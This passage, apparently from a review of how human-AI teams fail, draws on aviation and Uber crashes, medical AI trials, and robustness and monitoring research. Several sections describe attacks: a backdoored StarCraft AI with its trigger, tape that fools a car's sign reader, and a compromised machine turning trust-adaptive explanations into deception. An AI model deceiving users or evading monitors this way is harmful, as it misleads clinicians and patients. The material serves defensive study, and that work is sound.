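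A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, a broken sensor again indicated that the nose was too high, which set off cockpit warnings and then repeated nose-down commands. In the final minutes, according to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the crew switched off the tail motor, as the earlier Lion Air crew had done, but could not move the tail surface by hand. After electric power to the motor returned, MCAS lowered the nose again.

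American and Ethiopian investigators disagree about this crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2022) published its own comments after the Ethiopian bureau left them out of its final report. The NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. It also objected to the Ethiopian finding about missing documentation, because Boeing had sent all operators information about MCAS four months before the crash. If the crew had received that information, it did not prevent the crash.

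The disagreement about the vane matters little for mutual failure, since MCAS would have acted on any false reading of that kind. The missing analysis of the crew matters more, because without it investigators can show what the machine did to the aircraft but not why the crew responded as they did. Aviation Week criticises the Ethiopian report for ignoring human factors, the study of how people perceive and respond to their equipment.

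### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crossing. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an operator behind the wheel whose job was to watch the road and intervene. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the system classified her.

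| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
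| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The sensors followed Herzberg almost continuously, but the system discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification. It therefore treated her as a new object several times and could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and when it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it predicted that she would travel along her lane, as traffic usually does.

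The system then left the emergency to the operator. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave no alert when the delay began. When the delay ended, the system calculated that it could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. In that situation it was programmed to sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake as hard as it could to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

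The one-second delay probably did less damage than other parts of the design. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Tempe police estimated that the Volvo could brake on that road at an average of 0.92 g (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity). At that rate it would have stopped in about 21 metres. But Uber had limited automatic braking to 0.71 g and had limited how quickly it could build up, so reaching full force would have taken about 1.4 seconds. With those limits, the car would still have hit her at about 30 mph or more even if it had started braking immediately. Before the delay began, the system had already lost more than four seconds to its changing classifications.

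The operator also failed. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

By a rough calculation, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.92 g needs about 52 metres to stop from 45 mph, a distance the car covered in 2.6 seconds. The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. An alert within the next three seconds might have prevented the crash, if the operator had reacted as quickly as someone already watching the road.

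Uber also deactivated Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's driving system was running. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one less than five months before the crash, while companies such as General Motors' Cruise used two. Uber could check recordings of its operators but rarely did.

Whether this was a mutual failure depends on why the operator looked away. The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. If she would have watched the road in an ordinary car, the automation made her perform worse, and the team did worse than she would have done alone. But people also use phones in ordinary cars, and one crash cannot show how much of the distraction the automation caused.

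Uber's later changes closely matched the failures. The revised system kept an object's history when its classification changed, and braked as hard as its limits allowed even when it could only make a collision less severe. Uber also brought back the second operator and monitored operators' attention in real time. It told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Because the engineers had just studied that crash, the claim is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different event.

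### Learned components and attackers

Of these accidents, only the Uber crash is likely to have involved a learned component. Developers normally train object classifiers on labelled sensor data, while the A330's computers and MCAS followed rules that engineers had written. No attacker caused these accidents, which began with ice, a miscalibrated sensor, a sensor that a bird probably broke, and software that could not recognise a person crossing the road.

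No publicly documented accident appears to show an adversarial perturbation cascading through a human-machine team. The closest cases are demonstrations. In *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign. The camera of a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph, and the car began to accelerate until the driver, who was expecting the attack, braked.

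The lack of a documented attack is weak evidence that none has occurred. A perturbation may be too small for anyone to notice, and investigators could find it only if the machine had stored its exact inputs and the investigators thought to test them. If an AI stethoscope kept its answer but deleted the recording, nobody could later tell an attack from an ordinary mistake. An organisation that discovered an attack might also have reasons to keep it secret.

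The Uber crash gives some idea of what could follow a successful attack on a similar car. If an attacker made a classifier's output unstable, the system would, without further interference, lose the object's history, hold back its brakes and rely on a person who might not be looking. Accident records lack an example of an attacker causing this kind of instability.

A 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, may eventually provide evidence about over-reliance on AI in war. It killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran, in which the US military used Maven, Palantir's targeting system. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) cites press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports Palantir's response that there is no evidence its software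 was at fault. The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November 2026, so nobody outside the investigation can establish what the system recommended, what people checked, or whether either one's failure affected the other.

### A screening trial that counts successes

Accident files seldom include cases where a person caught a machine's mistake or a machine caught a person's. They also leave out the total number of flights, journeys or decisions, so they cannot show how often teams fail. A field trial follows everyone in the study, whatever the outcome, and can compare teams with people working without the machine.

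In the largest such trial in breast screening, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In one, an AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the mammograms with lower scores and two read those with the highest, using the AI's output as an aid. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*.

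| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers, diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

On average, the teams with AI found more cancers, and false alarms were no more common. Because the women were randomly assigned, differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gain. Interim results had also shown a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload, according to a 2026 report by the news service ecancer.

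Most of the increase in the share of cancers found at screening came from finding 76 more cancers there. Interval cancers fell by only 11, or 12%, which could be due to chance. If they had not fallen, the share found at screening would still have risen to 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial is good evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers, but weaker evidence that it prevented many from being missed until they caused symptoms.

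This result is consistent with the laboratory experiments in which AI errors misled mammogram readers, because those experiments deliberately included many such errors, while the trial tested a machine that was working normally. The trial's average would also reveal little about a brief malfunction, because researchers enrolled women over about 20 months. If the AI had failed for one week and the radiologists had missed every cancer in its group that week, then at the trial's rates they would have missed about four cancers that they would otherwise have found. The share found at screening would have fallen from 80.5% to 79.5%, a drop that would have looked like random variation.

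The design also allows a kind of mutual failure that the average does not measure. If a malfunction gave low risk scores to mammograms showing cancer, they would go to one radiologist instead of two. That radiologist would also see the low score, which might make a faint sign of cancer seem less important. Researchers could test this by sending a random sample of low-scoring mammograms to a second radiologist who cannot see the score.

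### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The Swedish trial compared people using AI with people not using it, but did not test what happened to radiologists' own skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for an effect on doctors' skill at four centres in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel through a camera, and the AI marks suspicious areas on the screen. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

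| Type of colonoscopy | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate in unassisted colonoscopies fell by 6 percentage points. The fall remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI may have made the doctors less motivated and focused when they worked without it.

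If that is right, using the AI made the doctors worse at working without it. A centre whose AI broke down would then perform worse than it did before it bought the system.

But the researchers did not assign centres at random to introduce AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if they had never used AI. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers did not record.

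Detection with AI was 25.3%, also below the earlier unaided rate, though the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. This result is consistent with both sides of the dispute. Doctors may have become less skilled, with the AI making up for part of the loss, or heavier workloads or a change in patients may have lowered detection in every colonoscopy, with the AI helping a little.

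Three months seems a short time for doctors to lose an ability they had practised thousands of times, so "deskilling" may be the wrong word. They might have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less actively when working without it. That habit would harm patients just as much while it lasted, but it might disappear after a few days of unassisted work, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

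Comparing the four centres with similar ones that had not yet introduced AI would help separate these explanations. If detection fell equally in both groups, AI would be an unlikely cause. If it fell only where doctors had used AI, and both groups had become equally busy, the case that AI contributed would be much stronger. Following the same doctors through several weeks without AI would then show whether they had lost a skill or only a habit of searching.

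## Trials of training, timing and explanation as safeguards

The Air France copilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude, and nobody had told the Lion Air crews about MCAS. Training people for the machine's failures is therefore an obvious remedy. Designers can also change when a person sees the machine's answer, or what explanation comes with it. Researchers have tried all three measures, but mostly with machines that made mistakes at a steady rate. People can get used to such a machine, so a measure that works with it may not work when a usually reliable machine fails.

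### Training crews for a faulty pilot

Johnson and colleagues tested training with a machine that did break down. Their 30 crews used the same drone simulator as the hijacking experiment, and an experimenter again played the synthetic pilot. Every crew learned the controls and flew a practice mission, and ten crews received no further training.

Another ten received coordination training. During their practice mission, the pilot sent its own information early and asked teammates for missing information after 20 seconds instead of 60. The researchers hoped that people would copy this and cope better when equipment failed. The last ten received calibration training. They were told that the pilot was still in development and prone to malfunctions, and during the practice mission it responded so slowly that they had to resend a message. The researchers expected this group to do better when the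 pilot itself failed.

The crews then flew five missions, with faults in the last four.

| Training | Pilot failures | Equipment failures | Trust in the pilot at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Overcame more than the basic group (p = 0.024) | No difference | Similar to the basic group |
| Calibration | No improvement | No difference | Higher than in both other groups |

Both predictions were wrong. Coordination training helped with the fault it was not designed for, probably because a pilot that has misunderstood a message needs correct information quickly, and these crews had become used to sending it early. Equipment failures required crews to improvise. When the photographer could no longer send messages to the pilot, for example, the crew had to route them through the navigator, which the training had not covered.

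The benefit took only one practice mission, but the evidence for it is limited. Each crew faced three pure pilot failures, so each group had only 30 chances to overcome one. The main analysis pooled the one hijacking with the two misunderstandings, so it can't show whether the training helped against a pilot that sends false messages.

Calibration training kept trust steady as measured by one question ("I trusted the pilot"), but a longer questionnaire showed no such effect. Steadier trust may have made no difference to performance because only the pilot could fly the aircraft. Someone who correctly distrusted the pilot could do little except keep sending messages or give up. A clinician who can listen to the patient has an alternative to relying on the machine, so learning about the machine's limits might be more useful in a clinic.

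General training in AI does not seem to be enough to protect physicians from its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested physicians in Pakistan. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers, according to Bihorac (2026) in *When you work with intelligent machines*. On six written cases, those who could consult accurate advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%. One wrong answer cited a muscle test that was not in the patient's file.

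As Bihorac points out, everyone took the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped. No group worked without AI either, so some of the 11.6-point gap may be the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

### Knowing where the machine fails

Calibration training taught crews that the pilot might fail, but not when. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) gave participants more specific knowledge. The participants played a small version of the strategy game StarCraft II, defending a base with two groups of five marines. They could control both groups or hand one to an AI.

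The researchers had "poisoned" the AI so that in certain situations it stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy. This made it perform badly in about a third of the rounds. One trigger was an enemy in the bottom left quarter of the map while the player had an odd number of marines.

Participants then studied explanations showing what in the scene had led to each of the AI's actions. Afterwards they understood the AI better and scored higher. They chose more wisely when to use it, and many also avoided its fault by positioning their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter, so the trigger never occurred and the AI kept working. Practice may have contributed, since the explanations came after earlier rounds with the AI, but Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without explanations.

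Some participants resisted the explanations. Several called the AI "terrible" after a few failures and avoided it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail that way. Participants gave up their wrong ideas only after reading explanations aloud and comparing clear examples of good and bad play.

The poisoned AI resembles a model with a backdoor, which works normally until an attacker's chosen trigger appears. But these explanations were truthful, and the triggers involved things a player can see and name, such as position, health and number of units. The explanations came from a separate statistical model that described the AI's behaviour in those terms, so it could not have described a trigger hidden in a faint pattern of pixels. The AI also failed often enough to provide plenty of examples, whereas a real backdoor might be triggered only once.

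Druce and colleagues conclude that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one. Suppose a simple AI is right in 85% of cases, and its user can recognise the kind of case it gets wrong. The user handles those cases alone, with 80% accuracy, and follows the AI in the rest. The team is then right in 85% + 0.15 × 80% = 97% of cases. If a complex AI is right in 95% of cases but fails unpredictably, a user who always follows it is also right in 95%.

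The simple AI's advantage depends on the user recognising the bad cases. If the user spots only half of them, the team's accuracy falls to 91%, and the user must spot five in six for the team to match the one with the complex AI. A predictable weakness is also easier for an opponent to exploit.

Some AIs may follow no general rule that a user could learn. Druce and colleagues had earlier trained an AI to play the Atari game Amidar about as well as a person. When they made small changes to the game, such as marking part of the board as already visited, its score collapsed. They concluded that it had memorised good moves for familiar situations, so there was no general strategy to explain.

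### Making people think first

A person who knows that a machine can fail may still accept its answer without thinking. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 online participants. They looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

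Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table combines these three forcing designs because they did not differ significantly. Its last row is a rough calculation from the other two rows.

| Correct choice of ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
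|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| When the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of participants who accepted its choice from 64% to 48%. It recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice, and people with no AI still did much better. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. On the harder measure, which also required choosing the best substitute, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking.

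The AI in the meal task made mistakes, but its performance never deteriorated. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, the AI did deteriorate, and cognitive forcing did not help the physicians who used it. The results may differ because the AI's answers were easier to check in the meal task. All of its mistakes there came from failing to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, and the screen listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who stopped to look could see that the rice, for example, was missing. Thinking longer would not have made a faint murmur easier for the physicians to hear.

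The physicians also had less over-reliance to correct. They seem to have adopted the AI's answer in only about a quarter of cases, far below the 64% in the meal task. Mental effort is another possible explanation, since *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can increase cognitive load and reduce performance. However, the physicians' first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, which suggests that the extra step did not tire them.

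Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, also suggests that the experiment showed no benefit because the failure was abrupt and many participants were trainees. These explanations are weaker, because both groups faced the same failure and the meal task worked with people who had no medical training.

### Second opinions

Physicians can use an AI as a second opinion by answering before they see its answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared this with seeing the AI's answer first, using 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work collaboratively. Physicians scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could easily be chance. Without AI they scored 75%. On final diagnoses and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored significantly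 higher, by 8.9 points.

The AI was working well, scoring 87% by itself, so its influence mostly helped. The trial cannot show which order is safer when the AI is failing.

It did reveal a flaw in the second-opinion design. Physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the AI was supposed to ignore them in its assessment. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of 29 sampled cases when it had seen them, and in 3% of another 29 when it had not. Its agreement was therefore weak evidence that the physician was right. Bihorac suggests having the physician and the AI each record an impression before either sees the other's.

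The second opinion can also come from another machine. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training received six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings by three language models from other families. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

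This trial is more relevant to a failing machine than most of the others, because half the advice was wrong. But the physicians received both cues together, so the gain can't be credited to the traffic light alone. The light would also stay green if the other models made the same mistake, as they might if all the models received the same faulty test result.

### Explanations that adapt to trust

Explaining the machine's answer does not reliably protect people from its errors. Bihorac describes a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered the accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. The clinicians regained little of that accuracy when they were shown which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used.

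*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) proposes changing the explanation according to how much the person trusts the AI. The participants were laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing written cases, and each worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and could then revise their own. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

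Doctors' trust in the AI affected whether they accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The adaptive system is meant to correct for both tendencies. If trust is below 5, the next answer comes with a few sentences supporting it. If trust is above 8, the answer comes with a counter-explanation, for example that the symptoms suggest bronchitis but another condition could also cause them. From 5 to 8, the person sees only the answer and the confidence figure.

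Srinivasan and Thomason report that supporting explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38% when trust was low, and that counter-explanations improved accuracy by 8% to 20% when trust was high. These figures cover only problems where trust was at one of these extremes and the person had initially disagreed with the AI, so the effect over a whole session was smaller.

A further test used a real language model, Llama 3.1, with 30 people in each group. Adapting the explanations reduced under-reliance at low trust from 65.1% to 44.4%, and over-reliance at high trust from 56.4% to 42.4%. Few safeguards have reduced both. Timing mattered, because doctors who saw supporting explanations on every case became less accurate. A forced ten-second pause at high trust, without any explanation, also reduced over-reliance.

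The simulated AI in the main experiments was right 64% or 71% of the time and never broke down. If it had, people's trust would have fallen for good reason, and the system would have responded with explanations supporting its wrong answers. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual reliability, but that requires knowing the AI has degraded.

The method also requires a measure of how much people trust the AI. Participants reported their trust after every problem, just after learning who was right. Clinicians seldom get such feedback. When the researchers tried to infer trust from the record of answers and outcomes instead, their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with reported trust.

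A compromised machine could turn the method against its user by defending a false answer when trust was low and leaving out the counter-explanation when trust was high. An attacker could also use the trust ratings to judge when a lie was most likely to succeed. People may not notice the deception. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that a persuasive explanation can raise laypeople's trust in an AI's skin diagnosis whether or not the diagnosis is right. Taking the explanation from a separate system, as in the StarCraft study, would make the attack harder unless the attacker had compromised that system too.

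### Over-reliance and under-reliance together

Switching off a hospital's heart model would end over-reliance on it, but clinicians would lose its correct answers too. Milder safeguards can also reduce the benefit people get from correct answers. In the meal task, cognitive forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong, but apparently lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

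If people behaved the same way with other machines, forcing would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 percentage points with a machine that was right 95% of the time, and raise it by 7 points with one that was right half the time. Trials with a reliable machine could therefore lead people to reject a safeguard that would help when the machine breaks down, and trials with a faulty machine could lead them to adopt one that does harm in normal use.

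Srinivasan and Thomason measure inappropriate reliance by adding the rates of under-reliance and over-reliance, but this does not solve the problem. Consider 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a person who is right 80% of the time and a machine that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors. They disagree in 230 cases, and the machine is right in 190 of them. Each percentage point of under-reliance therefore means 1.9 fewer correct answers, while each point of over-reliance means 0.4 fewer. If the machine's accuracy falls to 50%, these losses become 1.0 and 4.0. Readers can't tell whether a safeguard would help a particular team unless the trial reports both rates separately, along with how often the machine was wrong.

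## Engineering measures that contain a failed teammate

Training, timing and explanations all rely on the person to cope with a machine that has already gone wrong. Engineers can also make the fault less likely, detect it sooner, keep it from reaching the other teammate, and repair or replace the failed member. Each measure involves a tradeoff and makes the team depend on something new, which can also fail.

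### Making the model harder to fool

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence against adversarial perturbations. Engineers repeatedly search for small changes to inputs that make the current model give a wrong answer, and train it to answer the altered inputs correctly. The model becomes better at resisting such changes but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss for 186 adversarially trained image classifiers. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the most robust model classified 78.8% of unaltered images and 62.1% of attacked ones correctly. The best ordinary model classified 91.0% of unaltered images correctly, 12.2 points more. Some of that gap comes from differences in design. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the robust ImageNet models lost 8.5 points on average. The newest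 of the 186 models dates from 2024, so later ones may do better.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, the robust model gets 62.1 more right per 100 attacked images and 12.2 fewer right per 100 unattacked ones. It therefore makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 16% of images are attacked. Few systems are likely to face that many attacks, although an attacker may pick the images where a mistake does the most harm.

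Newer methods can reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested one such method on models that identify where a photograph was taken. For one model, it raised accuracy under attack from zero to 47.3% and reduced ordinary accuracy by 4.6 points, which lowers the break-even point to attacks on about 9% of images. Plain adversarial training reached 56.1% under attack but lost roughly three times as much ordinary accuracy.

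With either method, the team depends on the engineers' guess about what an attacker will do. A model trained to resist faint noise in a heart recording may still fail if the attacker shifts the recording in time.

### Certified robustness

A certified defence proves that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer to a particular input. In randomized smoothing, the most widely applicable method, the model classifies many copies of the input with random noise added, and the majority answer wins. Two inputs that differ only slightly produce noisy copies that largely overlap, so the votes for them can't differ much. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, give the size of change that the majority answer is certain to survive as

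R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is the winning answer's share of the votes (which must exceed one half), and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, a 61% share gives R = 0.14 and a 90% share gives 0.64.

Estimating p reliably takes many runs of the model. In Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski's *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), 2,000 runs per image produced a certificate at R = 0.14 for 70% of ImageNet images. 56% of images were both certified and classified correctly, so about one in five certified answers was stable but wrong.

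The certified changes are also tiny. Spread evenly over a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 0.14 alters each colour value by less than a tenth of one step on a 256-step scale. The attacks in Bunzel's ImageNet figures could alter every value by four steps, so the 56% and the 62.1% measure protection against very different attacks.

Some certificates take 100,000 runs, or nearly two minutes per image on one graphics card. Park and colleagues trained a second model to predict the result of the vote in a single run, and came within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy achieved with up to 10,000 runs. The computation saved makes up for the extra training after about 100,000 uses. Zargarbashi and colleagues also cut the certificate to one run, plus 50 to choose the answer, but weakened the guarantee. Their method will approve an answer that an attack has changed in at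 most 5% of cases on average, but this limit doesn't apply to any particular patient.

Engineers can also build the model so that its score changes by at most K for each unit of change in the input. If the score is m away from the point where the answer would flip, no input change smaller than m/K can flip it. Checking this takes one run of the model and no voting, but the limit restricts the model's design, and such models have done poorly on large tasks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier models of this kind.

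In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that a certificate does not show whether an answer is right or whether an attacker has already altered the input. A heart model that answered "normal" for every patient would receive a certificate every time. If people read "certified" as "safe", the certificate could cause over-reliance. Attackers who can see certificates may use them to guide their search, so Cullen and colleagues suggest showing them only to trusted users.

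In their view, the only reliable information is that a certificate is missing. A team could send cases without a certificate to a person, but at the rate in Zargarbashi and colleagues' experiment, that person would review 30% of all cases.

### What a robust model adds to a team

Making a model more robust improves the team's accuracy less than the model's, because people don't always follow the model. Suppose a clinician with an unaided accuracy of 80% follows the model in half of cases. If robust training raises the model's accuracy on attacked recordings from zero to 62%, the team's accuracy on them rises by 31 points, from 40% to 71%. If the clinician hears that the model is now "robust" and starts following it in 80% of cases, the team's accuracy rises to only 66%.

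The gain is smaller still if the clinician already catches most of the attacks that the training prevents. In Fan and colleagues' simulations, the person's accuracy mattered more than the model's, so a hospital with a limited budget might get more protection from keeping its clinicians good at listening to hearts than from raising model robustness by a few points.

### Finding the routes before a failure

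Designers can look for the routes a failure might take before anyone uses the system. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method with five steps:

1. Draw the team's work as an activity diagram, with a separate lane for each member. Within each lane, actions follow a cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting.
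2. Mark every arrow that crosses from one lane to another. These are the points where a person and a machine affect each other.
3. Go through a general list of possible failures for each arrow. For the machine's output, the analyst asks about accuracy, bias, consistency, sensitivity to small changes, expressed uncertainty and behaviour on unusual inputs. For the person, the analyst asks whether they might use the output in a way the designer did not intend, or ignore it.
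4. Rewrite each general failure in terms of the actual job.
5. Trace each failure back to its possible causes and forward to its effects.

One example is an invented system that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings. It fails if it makes a recommendation that the controller can't understand in time. Engineers can trace this failure back to possible causes, such as unusual traffic or advice that keeps changing as the data shift slightly. They can also trace it forward to its possible effects. The controller might ignore the system from then on, or accept its advice without understanding it.

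Applied to the clinician and the heart model, the method might produce this table.

| Interaction | Failure | Possible cause | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician's stethoscope sends a recording to the model | The recording is too faint | Wrong position, or a worn microphone | The model misses the murmur, and with a worn microphone the clinician does too |
| The model displays "normal" to the clinician | The answer is wrong, with no sign of doubt | Malfunction, unusual patient or attack | The clinician dismisses a murmur, or stops using the model after discovering several errors |
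| The clinician's diagnosis becomes a training label | The label is wrong | The clinician gave way to the model | The next version learns the mistake |

The cause in the last row is also an effect in the row above, so the two failures form a loop. Taking the training labels from ultrasound scans would break the loop, but it would not help a patient whose murmur the clinician has just dismissed. That patient needs a measure that acts on the display or on the clinician's decision.

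Larwood and colleagues did not test whether analysts find more hazards this way, and they offer no fixed procedure for the tracing. The analysis takes experts' time, and the team then depends on a diagram that goes out of date when the software or the clinic's routine changes.

A diagram can also miss failures in which every member of the team works normally. Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that a team can fail this way when its members' assumptions about each other no longer match. For example, clinicians might leave faint murmurs to the model, while its designers expect clinicians to catch them. They conclude that engineers must test the behaviour of the whole team, but they report no experiment.

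### Detecting a fault that no single user can see

People often miss a machine's decline, as the heart-sound participants did, or recognise it only after the harm is done, like the quiz players in Musaffar and colleagues' study. One reason is that each person sees too few cases. Monitoring software can pool cases from many users to look for drift and sudden malfunctions.

When the model's accuracy fell from 90% to 60% in the heart-sound experiment, a typical physician's disagreements with it would have risen from about 2.7 to 4.4 in ten recordings. Even with the 90% accurate model, a physician would disagree on four or more of ten recordings about 27% of the time, so four disagreements are no reason for alarm. Across 100 physicians with ten recordings each, total disagreements would rise from about 270 to about 440. Chance would seldom change the total by more than 30, so the fault would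 be obvious after one batch.

This works only if physicians record their own judgement before they see the model's. If they see its answer first and adopt it, the data won't show where they would have disagreed. Cognitive forcing did not protect the physicians in that experiment, but it could still be worth using because it gives the monitor independent judgements to compare.

A rise in disagreements shows that something has changed, but not what. To find out, the hospital could do ultrasound scans on a random sample of patients, including some whom both the physician and the model called normal. The scans cost money, and every false alarm takes up working time.

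Monitoring is also weak against a targeted attack. If an attacker altered ten of the 1,000 recordings, the expected number of disagreements would rise by only about five. Clinicians might become less watchful because they assume the monitor will catch any fault. They would then depend on a system whose own failure could go unnoticed at every hospital at once.

The machine can also report its own uncertainty. Larwood and colleagues suggest a warning when an input is close to the limits of what the designers planned for, though they admit that such inputs can be hard to detect. A low-confidence warning gives the clinician a good reason to listen again. High confidence is much less informative, since a faulty model can report it for a wrong answer. Too many warnings would use up the clinician's attention, which is the aim of a dual denial of decision attack.

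### Independent information and unaided work

After a fault occurs, the team can still avoid a mutual failure if the person has another source of information. If the microphone in a digital stethoscope is worn, for example, the clinician can listen with an ordinary stethoscope. An ultrasound scan gives even more independent evidence, but it costs more and takes longer. The backup must also work, and people may stop maintaining equipment they rarely use.

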